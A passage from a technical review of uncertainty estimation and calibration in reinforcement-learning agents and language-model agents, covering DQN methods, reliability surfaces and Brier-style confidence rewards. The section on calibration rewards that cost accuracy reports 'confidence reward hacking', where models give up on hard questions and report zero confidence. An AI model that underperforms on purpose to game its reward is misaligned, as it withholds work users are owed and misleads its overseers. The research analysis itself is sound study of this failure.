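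Deep kernel learning instead compares a compressed version of the observation with a set of learned reference points. If the observation is unlike all of them, the uncertainty returns to a high default level. An evidential network estimates how densely the training data cover the area around an observation and converts that density into an amount of evidence *n*. It then combines its own prediction χ with a deliberately vague default χ₀:

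χ_post = (n₀χ₀ + nχ) / (n₀ + n).

With n₀ = 1, as in these experiments, the network's own prediction gets 99% of the weight when *n* is 99 and almost none when *n* is close to zero. Charpentier and colleagues show that both methods become highly uncertain as the numbers in an observation grow without limit. The guarantee doesn't cover corrupted observations whose values look ordinary, such as the flipped readings in the sorting example.

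None of these quantities is a probability of success. In CartPole, one of the study's tasks, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. With the study's discount of 0.99, the remaining return in a perfect episode is about 87 at the start and 63 at the halfway point. The observation doesn't include the time step, so identical observations can have either value even if the pole is equally safe.

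The aleatoric estimate also misses randomness beyond the next step, because a DQN learns from a one-step target, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose that success gives a reward of 1, there is no discount, and a coin toss at the last step decides the outcome. Every state before the toss has a value of 0.5, so the target does not vary until the last step. A perfectly trained network would estimate zero aleatoric uncertainty until then, although the agent fails half the time.

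Distributional methods avoid this problem by predicting a set of quantiles for the return. They train on the whole predicted distribution at the next state, so the uncertainty of the coin toss carries back to earlier steps. If success means a return above some threshold, the fraction of quantiles above it estimates the probability of success. For example, if 17 of 20 evenly spaced quantiles lie above the threshold, the forecast is about 0.85.

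Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, built calibration into this kind of training. An extra loss term raises a quantile when too few targets fall below it and lowers it when too many do. The targets include the network's own forecasts for the next state, so even quantiles that agree with them still need to be compared with the returns of finished episodes. The experiments reported scores on five simplified Atari games, and the method's highest score beat that of an earlier uncertainty-aware method in four of them. None of the experiments tested corrupted observations. Stutts and colleagues also switched off a standard setting that makes the game repeat the agent's previous action 10% of the time, partly because the random actions interfered with calibration.

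They warn that the intended 90% coverage may not hold in reinforcement learning, where an agent can enter situations unlike those in its training data. In the paper's curve-fitting example, the model was trained on inputs between −3 and 3, and its epistemic uncertainty rose sharply outside that range. Its 90% intervals still fell short of 90% coverage on a test set that included such inputs.

### Detection, robustness and calibration

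An agent's response to noise can be good in three separate respects. Its confidence may reveal that the observations have changed, which is detection. Its success rate may stay high, which is robustness. Or its confidence may match its success rate, which is calibration. Suppose five agents all succeed in 90% of clean episodes and report 0.9 confidence, but respond differently when noise is added:

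| Response to noise | Success rate | Confidence | Detects the noise? | Robust? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters it out | 0.90 | 0.90 | no | yes | yes |
| Filters it out but loses confidence | 0.90 | 0.50 | yes | yes | no, too low |
| Fails without any warning | 0.30 | 0.90 | no | no | no, too high |
| Underestimates the damage | 0.30 | 0.60 | yes | no | no, too high |
| Estimates the damage correctly | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | no | yes |

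Researchers usually score detection with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random perturbed observation receives a higher uncertainty than a random clean one. This score doesn't depend on whether the agent fails or succeeds. The agent that underestimates the damage has a perfect detection AUROC of 1, even though its confidence is 0.3 too high.

Charpentier and colleagues measured detection and robustness in CartPole and two other small control tasks. To test detection, they replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network distinguished these from normal observations very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Ensembles had been the best-calibrated method in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers, so a method's success with classifiers does not guarantee useful uncertainty estimates in a DQN, although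 the two studies used different measures.

They also perturbed observations to varying degrees, multiplying them by 1 + x, where x is random noise centred on zero and the severity ε controls its spread. This corruption is mild for CartPole because a reading of zero stays at zero, and a pole that leans left still appears to lean left unless x falls below −1. A constant error in the measured angle could do more harm, since an upright pole would appear to lean.

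Reward fell for all four methods as the perturbation grew stronger, but Charpentier and colleagues report a consistent rise in epistemic uncertainty only for deep kernel learning and the evidential network. In these experiments, epistemic uncertainty was therefore not a reliable sign of falling reward for agents using dropout or an ensemble. The result does not establish that deep kernel learning and the evidential network were calibrated, since a rise in the variance or entropy of a value estimate does not show how many more episodes will fail.

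The study also compared two ways of choosing actions with the same trained networks. One drew a random sample from the epistemic distribution and took the action that looked best in it, and the other did the same with the aleatoric distribution. Epistemic sampling earned significantly more reward in all types of perturbed environment, so robustness depended on how actions were chosen as well as on the network's estimates. A forecast of success based only on the network and the current observation would be the same for both methods, so it could not match both success rates where they differed.

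*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate value, using only recent experience. As the policy improves, it stops visiting some early situations, and the networks may forget them. A situation can therefore be unfamiliar to the final agent even though it occurred during training.

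One study compared dropout, ensembles and related methods in four simulated robot tasks and four Atari games. To create unfamiliar situations, it changed gravity, friction and the size of body parts in the robot tasks, and in the games it used frames from advanced levels that human players had reached but the agents had not. These tests alter the environment or the situation without making the agent's observations less accurate.

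The action probabilities were almost useless for detecting unfamiliar states. In the four games, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53 for the probability of the most likely action and between 0.45 and 0.53 for the entropy of the action probabilities. Disagreement between value estimates worked better with Masksembles, a method that trains several partly overlapping versions of one network, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.88 across all eight tasks. With dropout, however, the AUROC was 0.40 in two robot tasks and 0.31 in a third. An AUROC below 0.5 means the agent tended to be more certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, which Bykovets and colleagues call particularly dangerous.

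High disagreement between value estimates did not always mean danger either. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, disagreement was high at the start of each episode, while the robot was still in the air and its choice of action made little difference.

Bykovets and colleagues used corrupted frames only in a side test on one game, Seaquest, where they gave the agent all-black and all-white frames, frames with three levels of added noise, and frames with parts hidden. The agent's uncertainty was generally above its average on clean frames, but they judged it unreliable for blank frames and very heavy noise. They then based their main benchmark on advanced game levels because they considered image noise a poor model of unfamiliar situations. This excludes the kind of input a faulty camera produces, though it is reasonable for testing whether an agent recognizes new parts of a game.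 The side test also measured only uncertainty, so it can't show whether the uncertainty matched any loss in score.

The study also shows that averaging agents that have learned different policies can fail. In a swimming task, four separately trained agents scored about 171 on average when one of them chose the actions. When the four were combined, the score fell to 0.4 because their actions didn't fit together. The spread of their value estimates also had a detection AUROC of only 0.26.

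### A reliability surface and what its confidence means

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a buyer to test an agent without access to its internals. The tester adds noise to the observations before they reach the agent and to the actions before they take effect. The tester repeats this at several strengths of each kind of noise to produce a reliability surface, which maps each combination of strengths to a failure rate. An episode counts as a failure if the agent does not complete the task or exceeds a fixed limit on unsafe behaviour.

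For each combination, the tester runs N episodes, counts the failures and calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate. The bound is the rate at which so few failures would be improbable. If there are no failures, it is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − p)ᴺ = δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.1, an agent that completes 45 episodes without failure has an upper bound just below 5%. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per combination and used a stricter δ for each so that all the bounds would hold together with 90% confidence. They certified an agent only where the bound was at most 5%.

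This 90% is the tester's confidence in the bound, not the agent's confidence that it will succeed in an episode. The agent outputs only actions, not a probability of success. Running more episodes tightens the bound but doesn't change the agent. The certificate covers the average episode under a given kind and strength of noise, and it can't be used to identify which episodes will fail.

The table shows failure rates on a navigation task with Gaussian noise. Noise strength is relative to the range of each reading or action. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO. The cost penalty discourages unsafe behaviour during training.

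| Training method | No noise | Action noise 0.10 | Action and observation noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 10.4% | 47.9% |
| PPO with cost penalty | 7.8% | 8.1% | 78.7% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 11.8% | 37.9% |
| TRPO with cost penalty | 2.9% | 3.0% | 68.2% |

Action noise alone hardly mattered, but adding observation noise made most agents fail far more often. The two agents trained with a cost penalty were the most reliable on clean observations but the least reliable on noisy ones. GS and colleagues trained only one agent with each method, so this reversal may not be a general effect of the penalty. The reversal does show that an agent's reliability on clean observations can be a poor guide to its reliability under noise.

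In a driving task, observation noise of 0.05 alone raised the PPO agent's failure rate from 19.5% to 74.5%, whereas action noise of 0.10 raised it only to 20.4%. Observation noise also reduced the share of episodes that exceeded the safety budget from 19.5% to 14.6%. The agent therefore looked safer by that measure, even though it failed to complete the task in 70% of episodes.

The method's reward guarantees are much less informative than its failure bounds. On the navigation task, the TRPO agent with a cost penalty earned an average reward of 21.6 under action noise of 0.10, but the guaranteed minimum for that average was −278. The formula for this minimum uses only the average and the range of possible rewards, which was very large.

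GS and colleagues report failure rates but do not test calibration, which would also require the agent to forecast its chance of success in each episode. The TRPO agent with a cost penalty succeeded in 97% of clean navigation episodes and 32% of those with both kinds of noise. If it had forecast a 97% chance of success in every episode, its confidence would have matched its success rate on clean observations but been 65 percentage points too high on noisy ones.

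## Language-model agents rewarded for calibrated confidence

A language model can state its confidence as part of its answer, so the training reward can depend on that stated confidence. Hathidara rewarded a forecast at every step of an episode. Other researchers reward one confidence number per question and then test the model on different kinds of question. An unfamiliar question is a distribution shift but not a corrupted observation, because the model still receives the question intact. Two experiments come closer to corruption, one by removing paragraphs that the model needs and the other by changing the search engine that an agent uses.

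### What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher average reward. The model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so training does not correct it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this reward also inflates the confidence implied by the model's own response probabilities. For a question *x*, the expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses *y*:

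J = Σ π(y | x), summed over correct responses.

A model can reach the maximum, 1, by putting all its probability on a single correct response or by dividing it among, say, ten correct ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that every optimal model does the former, but their proof shows only that such a model is optimal. In their experiments, the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, did rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98 as they trained it on maths problems.

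Ma and colleagues extend the argument to distribution shift. A model's response probabilities change smoothly with its input, so a model that is almost certain of its response to one question will be almost certain of the same response to a slightly altered one. But a slight alteration can make that response wrong, as when one digit in a sum changes. They therefore expect confident errors under shift, and the same reasoning would apply to a misread digit. However, the argument gives no estimate of how much a question can change before the model becomes less certain, and their main experiments use standard maths and coding problems, not altered ones.

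The results for stated confidence were more mixed. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, training with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE from 0.435 to 0.372 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.609 to 0.532. ECE improved because the model got more answers right, which brought its accuracy closer to its high confidence. As evidence of growing overconfidence, Ma and colleagues cite a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For response probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The latter figure is higher than the same model's ECE of 0.248, which is impossible under their printed definition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

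Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that training with a right-or-wrong reward improved calibration on familiar questions but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two different paragraphs. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, but average ECE on six unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on HotpotQA and barely changed on the other datasets. The trained model reported confidence near 1 almost everywhere, so its ECE depended mainly on its accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

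### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues add a Brier score to the reward. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

The last column of the table shows the average reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence q | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
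|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The average is highest when the model reports 0.6. In general, if the answer is correct with probability *p*, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so honest reporting is best whatever answer the model gives. An honest model then earns p², which grows with *p*, so it should give the answer most likely to be correct. The reward therefore favours both calibration and accuracy.

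The second step can fail with other proper scoring rules. Damani and colleagues consider any reward of the form λy − S(q, y), where S is a proper scoring rule that gives lower scores to better forecasts. The expected reward of an honest model is

W(p) = λp − p S(p, 1) − (1 − p) S(p, 0).

The slope of the expected reward with respect to *p* is λ − [S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0)], because the terms from the change in the report cancel at the honest value. More accurate answers therefore never reduce the expected reward if S(*p*, 1) − S(*p*, 0) is at most λ for every *p*. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no λ is large enough.

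With the logarithmic score and λ = 1, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being correct earns −0.30 on average, while a knowingly wrong answer reported with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues showed this failure in a toy task where a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. With the Brier reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it chose an invalid option with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. The same logarithmic reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward.

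In the proof, *p* is the model's chance of success under the conditions in which it receives the reward, so the proof doesn't establish that the model will report the right confidence for a new kind of question or a corrupted one.

### Missing evidence and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues removed evidence from some of their HotpotQA training questions. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. They kept both key paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest. Every question had eight paragraphs, so the number of paragraphs didn't reveal how many key ones were missing.

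This is a corrupted observation in the sense of missing data, since the true answer stays the same. On new questions with the same mixture of missing paragraphs, the model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.54 and 0.50 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas after both key paragraphs had been taken out. The untrained model answered "Italian" with 0.8 confidence. The model with the calibration reward answered "French" with 0.4 confidence and noted that no paragraph gave his nationality. (The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French".)

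However, the model had seen the same kind of gap in training, so its success doesn't show that calibration transfers to a new corruption. Ordinary HotpotQA, where both key paragraphs are always present, tests transfer to a different mixture of complete and incomplete evidence, and ECE there was only 0.03. As with the specked images in the sorting example, a model that can recognize when evidence is missing can stay calibrated when the share of such cases changes.

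Results on unfamiliar datasets were less consistent. The table gives averages over six of them, along with results for ordinary HotpotQA. The separate predictor is a second language model trained to estimate whether the first model's answer is correct.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
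| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On unfamiliar questions, the calibration reward halved ECE compared with the untrained model, but the remaining error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The model's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well on these questions (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA (0.69), but it was often too high or too low.

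The model was too confident on a hard dataset and not confident enough on an easy one, as we would expect if its confidence had stayed too close to the success rates it met in training. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was right only 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Only 9% of its CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the error there, and at least 0.21 must come from underconfidence. By the same reasoning, at least 0.22 of the error on SimpleQA must come from overconfidence.

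The model with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues explain that the model reported 85–100% confidence on every dataset, and that this one was easy enough for its accuracy to match. Its AUROC on CommonsenseQA was still 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the model with the calibration reward.

The improvement over the right-or-wrong reward also appeared with other models and training data. Average ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.29 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, ECE on other subjects was 0.25 with the calibration reward and 0.49 with the right-or-wrong reward. Showing the model 500 examples of written doubts about solutions before this training lowered the ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy there was only 43.8%, partly because the model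 often put an arbitrary number in place of its answer. Adding a two-sentence warning against this to the instructions raised accuracy to 49.8% but also raised ECE to 0.21.

The models in these experiments also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a number. Asking the model with the right-or-wrong reward to write one lowered its unfamiliar ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39. Removing the analysis from the model with the calibration reward raised its ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. The analysis helped, but the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

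Damani and colleagues used one check that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets. A developer could use this check on a deployed agent, although a model that repeats the same wrong answer with 0.9 confidence would pass it.

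### A contrary result on maths problems

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, found that a Brier reward can fail to transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The model first wrote its answer, which training left unchanged. It then gave a probability *u* that the answer was wrong and received

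1 − (u − e)²,

where *e* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. They compared this with a reward that replaces the right-or-wrong label by a smoother target. To make the target, they sampled several answers to each question and measured how much the meanings varied, using the von Neumann entropy

H = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a normalized table of similarities between the sampled answers. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they divide evenly between two unrelated meanings, H is log 2, or about 0.69. Because entropy isn't a probability, Jenane and colleagues used held-out questions to fit a curve from H to the chance of a wrong answer, which gave a target *t*. The reward was

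1 − max(0.05, |u − t|),

so any report within 0.05 of the target earned the maximum. They then tested the models on general-knowledge questions and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems absent from training.

| Method | General knowledge: ECE | AUROC | GSM8K: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.99% | 0.519 | 32.22% | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with brief reasoning | 34.17% | 0.662 | 22.25% | 0.622 |
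| Brier reward | 15.70% | 0.834 | 33.28% | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.15% | 0.667 |

The Brier-trained model was slightly worse calibrated on GSM8K than the untrained one. The second row is a fairer comparison because that model used the same instructions as the trained models. Brier training raised ECE by 11 percentage points relative to that model but improved AUROC from 0.622 to 0.669. The two trained models ranked their GSM8K answers equally well, so they differed in their level of confidence.

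This result agrees with Damani and colleagues' figures for GSM8K, though it appears to contradict their overall result. After training on HotpotQA with a Brier reward, their model had an ECE of 0.20 on GSM8K, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model and 0.20 for the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for the other two, respectively. In both studies, a Brier reward on factual questions improved discrimination on arithmetic problems but improved calibration little or not at all. Damani and colleagues' better overall result came from averaging over five other datasets.

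The studies also used different rewards. Jenane and colleagues rewarded only the uncertainty estimate, while Damani and colleagues' main method also trained the answer. But Damani and colleagues also tested a method similar to Jenane and colleagues', applying a Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence of a model already trained for accuracy. Its average ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.25, close to the main method's 0.21, so leaving the answer out of training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

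Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that rewards maximized by the same confidence report can still produce different errors if training stops short of the optimum. The Brier reward penalizes a misjudged confidence by (q − p)², so being 0.2 too high is penalized as much as being 0.2 too low. They designed other proper rewards that penalize errors in one direction more heavily. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more lightly tended to produce more overconfident models. This asymmetry can't explain the GSM8K result, though, because both of Jenane and colleagues' rewards treat errors in the two directions equally.

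The entropy target remains a plausible explanation. A right-or-wrong label is a noisy signal of a model's chance of success, while the entropy target gives a number between 0 and 1 for every question. A model could learn from it that disagreement among possible answers signals likely error, and this could apply to arithmetic too. But the curve relating entropy to error came from general-knowledge questions and may not hold for arithmetic. The entropy-trained model was also better calibrated on GSM8K than on familiar questions, so its average confidence may have happened to match its accuracy there. Results for one model on one unfamiliar dataset can't distinguish these explanations.

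The entropy target also misses mistakes that the model makes consistently, because it only identifies questions on which the model's answers vary. This would matter for some corrupted observations. If a false document leads the model to the same wrong answer in every sample, H is zero and the answer is labeled safe.

### When a calibration reward costs accuracy

A model can improve its calibration by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and work out which reward functions create an incentive for it. Doubling the Brier penalty is enough. A model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its probability of being right, *p*, then has an expected reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 0.5. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberate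 failure earns 0.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. Easy questions had lost no key paragraphs, medium questions had lost one, and hard questions had lost both.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
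| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The ordinary Brier penalty had little effect on accuracy, as the proof implies. The doubled penalty cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones, which suggests that the model gave up selectively. On ordinary HotpotQA, with no key paragraphs missing, even the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy. An incentive to give up may therefore have no visible effect until evidence is missing.

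A reward can also reduce accuracy without giving the model a reason to fail on purpose. On the easiest group in a set of difficult maths problems, one of Tan and colleagues' provably safe rewards cut accuracy from 53% to 33%, while the ordinary Brier reward gave 51%. One possible reason is that some safe rewards increase very little when the model makes progress on hard questions. When a model's chance of success rises from 0 to 0.1, its average reward rises by 0.1 under a right-or-wrong reward, 0.01 under the Brier reward, and only about 0.005 under the safe reward that cut accuracy to 33%. The randomness of training can easily obscure such small gains.

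Ma and colleagues offer another explanation. Suppose that a model's more confident responses are more often correct. Training for accuracy then makes those responses more common, which raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, training for calibration makes them less common. When Ma and colleagues tested Damani and colleagues' reward, it lowered ECE on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 0.515 to 0.224, but it also cut accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell less, from 57.4% to 56.5%.

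This conflict isn't inevitable, because the model could keep its answer and change only the number it reports afterwards. Ma and colleagues build this separation into their own method. The answer receives a signal based on correctness, and the confidence receives a separate one,

−|q − [λ ȳ + (1 − λ) y]|,

where *y* is the outcome of one attempt, ȳ is the average outcome of a group of attempts at the same question, and λ sets their relative weight. The method reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 on the five maths benchmarks. Training the two parts together lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258.

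The group average is a less noisy target than a single outcome, much like the entropy target. But when Ma and colleagues used only the group average, ECE rose to 0.209, so a smoother target doesn't always help. Their combined signal isn't a proper scoring rule either. Suppose λ is 0.5, seven out of ten attempts succeed, and the model can't tell which ones. The target is then 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.35 for failed ones, and the best report is 0.85, although the true probability is 0.70. The design of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, although the method achieved it on these benchmarks.

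A developer can also leave confidence out of the reward. In *Prospective Hindsight*, the model predicts whether each attempt will succeed before it learns the outcome, and attempts that contradict the prediction get twice the usual weight in training. On science questions, the share of failures among predicted successes fell from 73.2% to 23.9% during training. Without the extra weight, it fell from 75.3% to 34.2%. These figures come from the first and last five steps of training, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to new conditions.

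### Agents that search and run code

A model that uses tools receives observations that can be wrong or irrelevant. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) first studied how tools affect confidence when the reward depends only on the answer. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one that answered directly, one that could use a tool by following written instructions, and one that had learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths problems.

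They measured average confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong, so every version faced the same questions.

| Task and tool | Accuracy: direct / instructed / trained | Confidence when wrong: direct / instructed / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 0.879 / 0.901 / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 0.859 / 0.911 / 0.967 |
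| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 0.968 / 0.915 / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% / 5.8% / 19.8% | 0.968 / 0.904 / 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 0.971 / 0.913 / 0.890 |

Using search made agents more confident in their wrong answers, while running code made them less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback from each tool. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even when none of it answers the question. An agent may treat any search results as support for its answer.

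The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changes the task along with the tool, since agents used search for factual questions and code for maths. The two trained versions also learned by different methods. A stronger test would give an agent both tools for the same questions. Running code also left the agents badly overconfident, with an average confidence of at least 0.868 in answers that were all wrong.

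Xuan and colleagues then added a calibration reward to the training of search agents. The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. One version used Damani and colleagues' reward, and another used the same formula with a third of the Brier penalty. Xuan and colleagues also designed a margin-separated reward, which pays

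1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a correct answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one.

A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, by contrast, both earn 0 when the agent reports zero confidence.

If β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, the margin-separated reward equals

(1 + β)y − β(q − y)²,

which is Damani and colleagues' formula with a larger payment for correctness. With β = 0.5, it is exactly 1.5 times the version with a third of the penalty. If the two weights differ, honest reporting is no longer best. With β₂ twice β₁, for instance, an agent with a 60% chance of success should report about 0.43.

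The table shows results on SimpleQA-verified, 1,000 factual questions that were not part of training. The agents still searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full Brier penalty | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, one-third Brier penalty | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
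| Qwen2.5-3B, margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full Brier penalty | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, margin-separated | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-4B, full Brier penalty | 33.1% | 0.036 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-4B, margin-separated | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

The margin-separated reward cut ECE by roughly two-thirds for all three models without a significant loss of accuracy. As a simple alternative, Xuan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the correctness-only agents, which lowered the 3B model's ECE only from 0.610 to 0.583. This was a weak baseline because they set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to data. The margin-separated reward also improved AUROC, which temperature scaling cannot do.

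The full Brier penalty produced the lowest ECE and by far the lowest accuracy, even though, according to the proof, it gives an agent no reason to answer badly. The proof assumes the agent can report its true probability. If the agent reports only 0 or 1, a report of 1 earns 2*p* − 1 on average, and a report of 0 earns nothing whether the answer is right or wrong. The agent therefore does best to report 0 whenever *p* is below 0.5, and it then has no reason to look for the right answer. Under the margin-separated reward, it would still earn 1 for being right.

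The published figures suggest that the agents mostly reported confidence values near 0 or 1. If every report is exactly 0 or 1, ECE and the Brier score are equal, because both equal the share of answers that contradict the report. For the 3B model with the full penalty, the two measures were identical to three decimal places on all three datasets. Ma and colleagues also observed that Damani and colleagues' reward drove confidence towards the extremes in a model that lost accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' own HotpotQA experiment, by contrast, many of the reports lay between 0.4 and 0.8, and accuracy barely fell. The very low ECE of Xuan and colleagues' agents may therefore partly reflect questions they had stopped trying to answer.

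For maths problems with code execution, the margin-separated reward lowered the 3B model's ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. ECE also fell on the harder AIME problems, from 0.692 to 0.573 for the 2024 set and from 0.687 to 0.519 for the 2025 set, but the agent remained severely overconfident on these problems, which it failed most often.

### A different search engine

In the test most relevant to corrupted observations, Xuan and colleagues replaced the copy of Wikipedia with a commercial web-search service. They describe live web results as noisier than the training environment because the results vary between searches and include extraneous text. They report that agents trained with the margin-separated reward stayed better calibrated than those trained only for correctness, and conclude that calibration transfers to noisy conditions.

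Web search gave the agents more informative observations for this task, not degraded ones. Accuracy on the SimpleQA-verified questions was higher with web search than with the Wikipedia copy, rising from about 36% to 76% for the 3B agents, from about 42% to 85% for the 4B agents, and from about 41% to 70% or more for the 7B agents. Web pages may have contained more irrelevant text, but they also supplied many more of the answers.

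Higher accuracy can improve an overconfident agent's calibration even if its confidence doesn't respond to the evidence. The 3B agent trained only for correctness had an accuracy of 0.348 and an ECE of 0.610 with the Wikipedia copy, which implies an average confidence of about 0.96. If it had kept reporting 0.96 with web search, its ECE would have fallen to about 0.20. A lower ECE with web search is therefore no evidence that an agent can judge noisy results.

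The comparison between agents using the same improved search engine is more informative. It suggests that some of the benefit of the calibration reward persists after a change of search engine. But the new engine improved the evidence, and overconfidence is most dangerous when evidence gets worse. The experiment doesn't establish whether the agents would lower their confidence if a search returned false or irrelevant passages and their accuracy fell.

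## Vision-language models trained and tested on degraded images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. As with image classifiers, a tester can corrupt the image without changing the correct answer. This is a more direct test than changing an agent's search engine.

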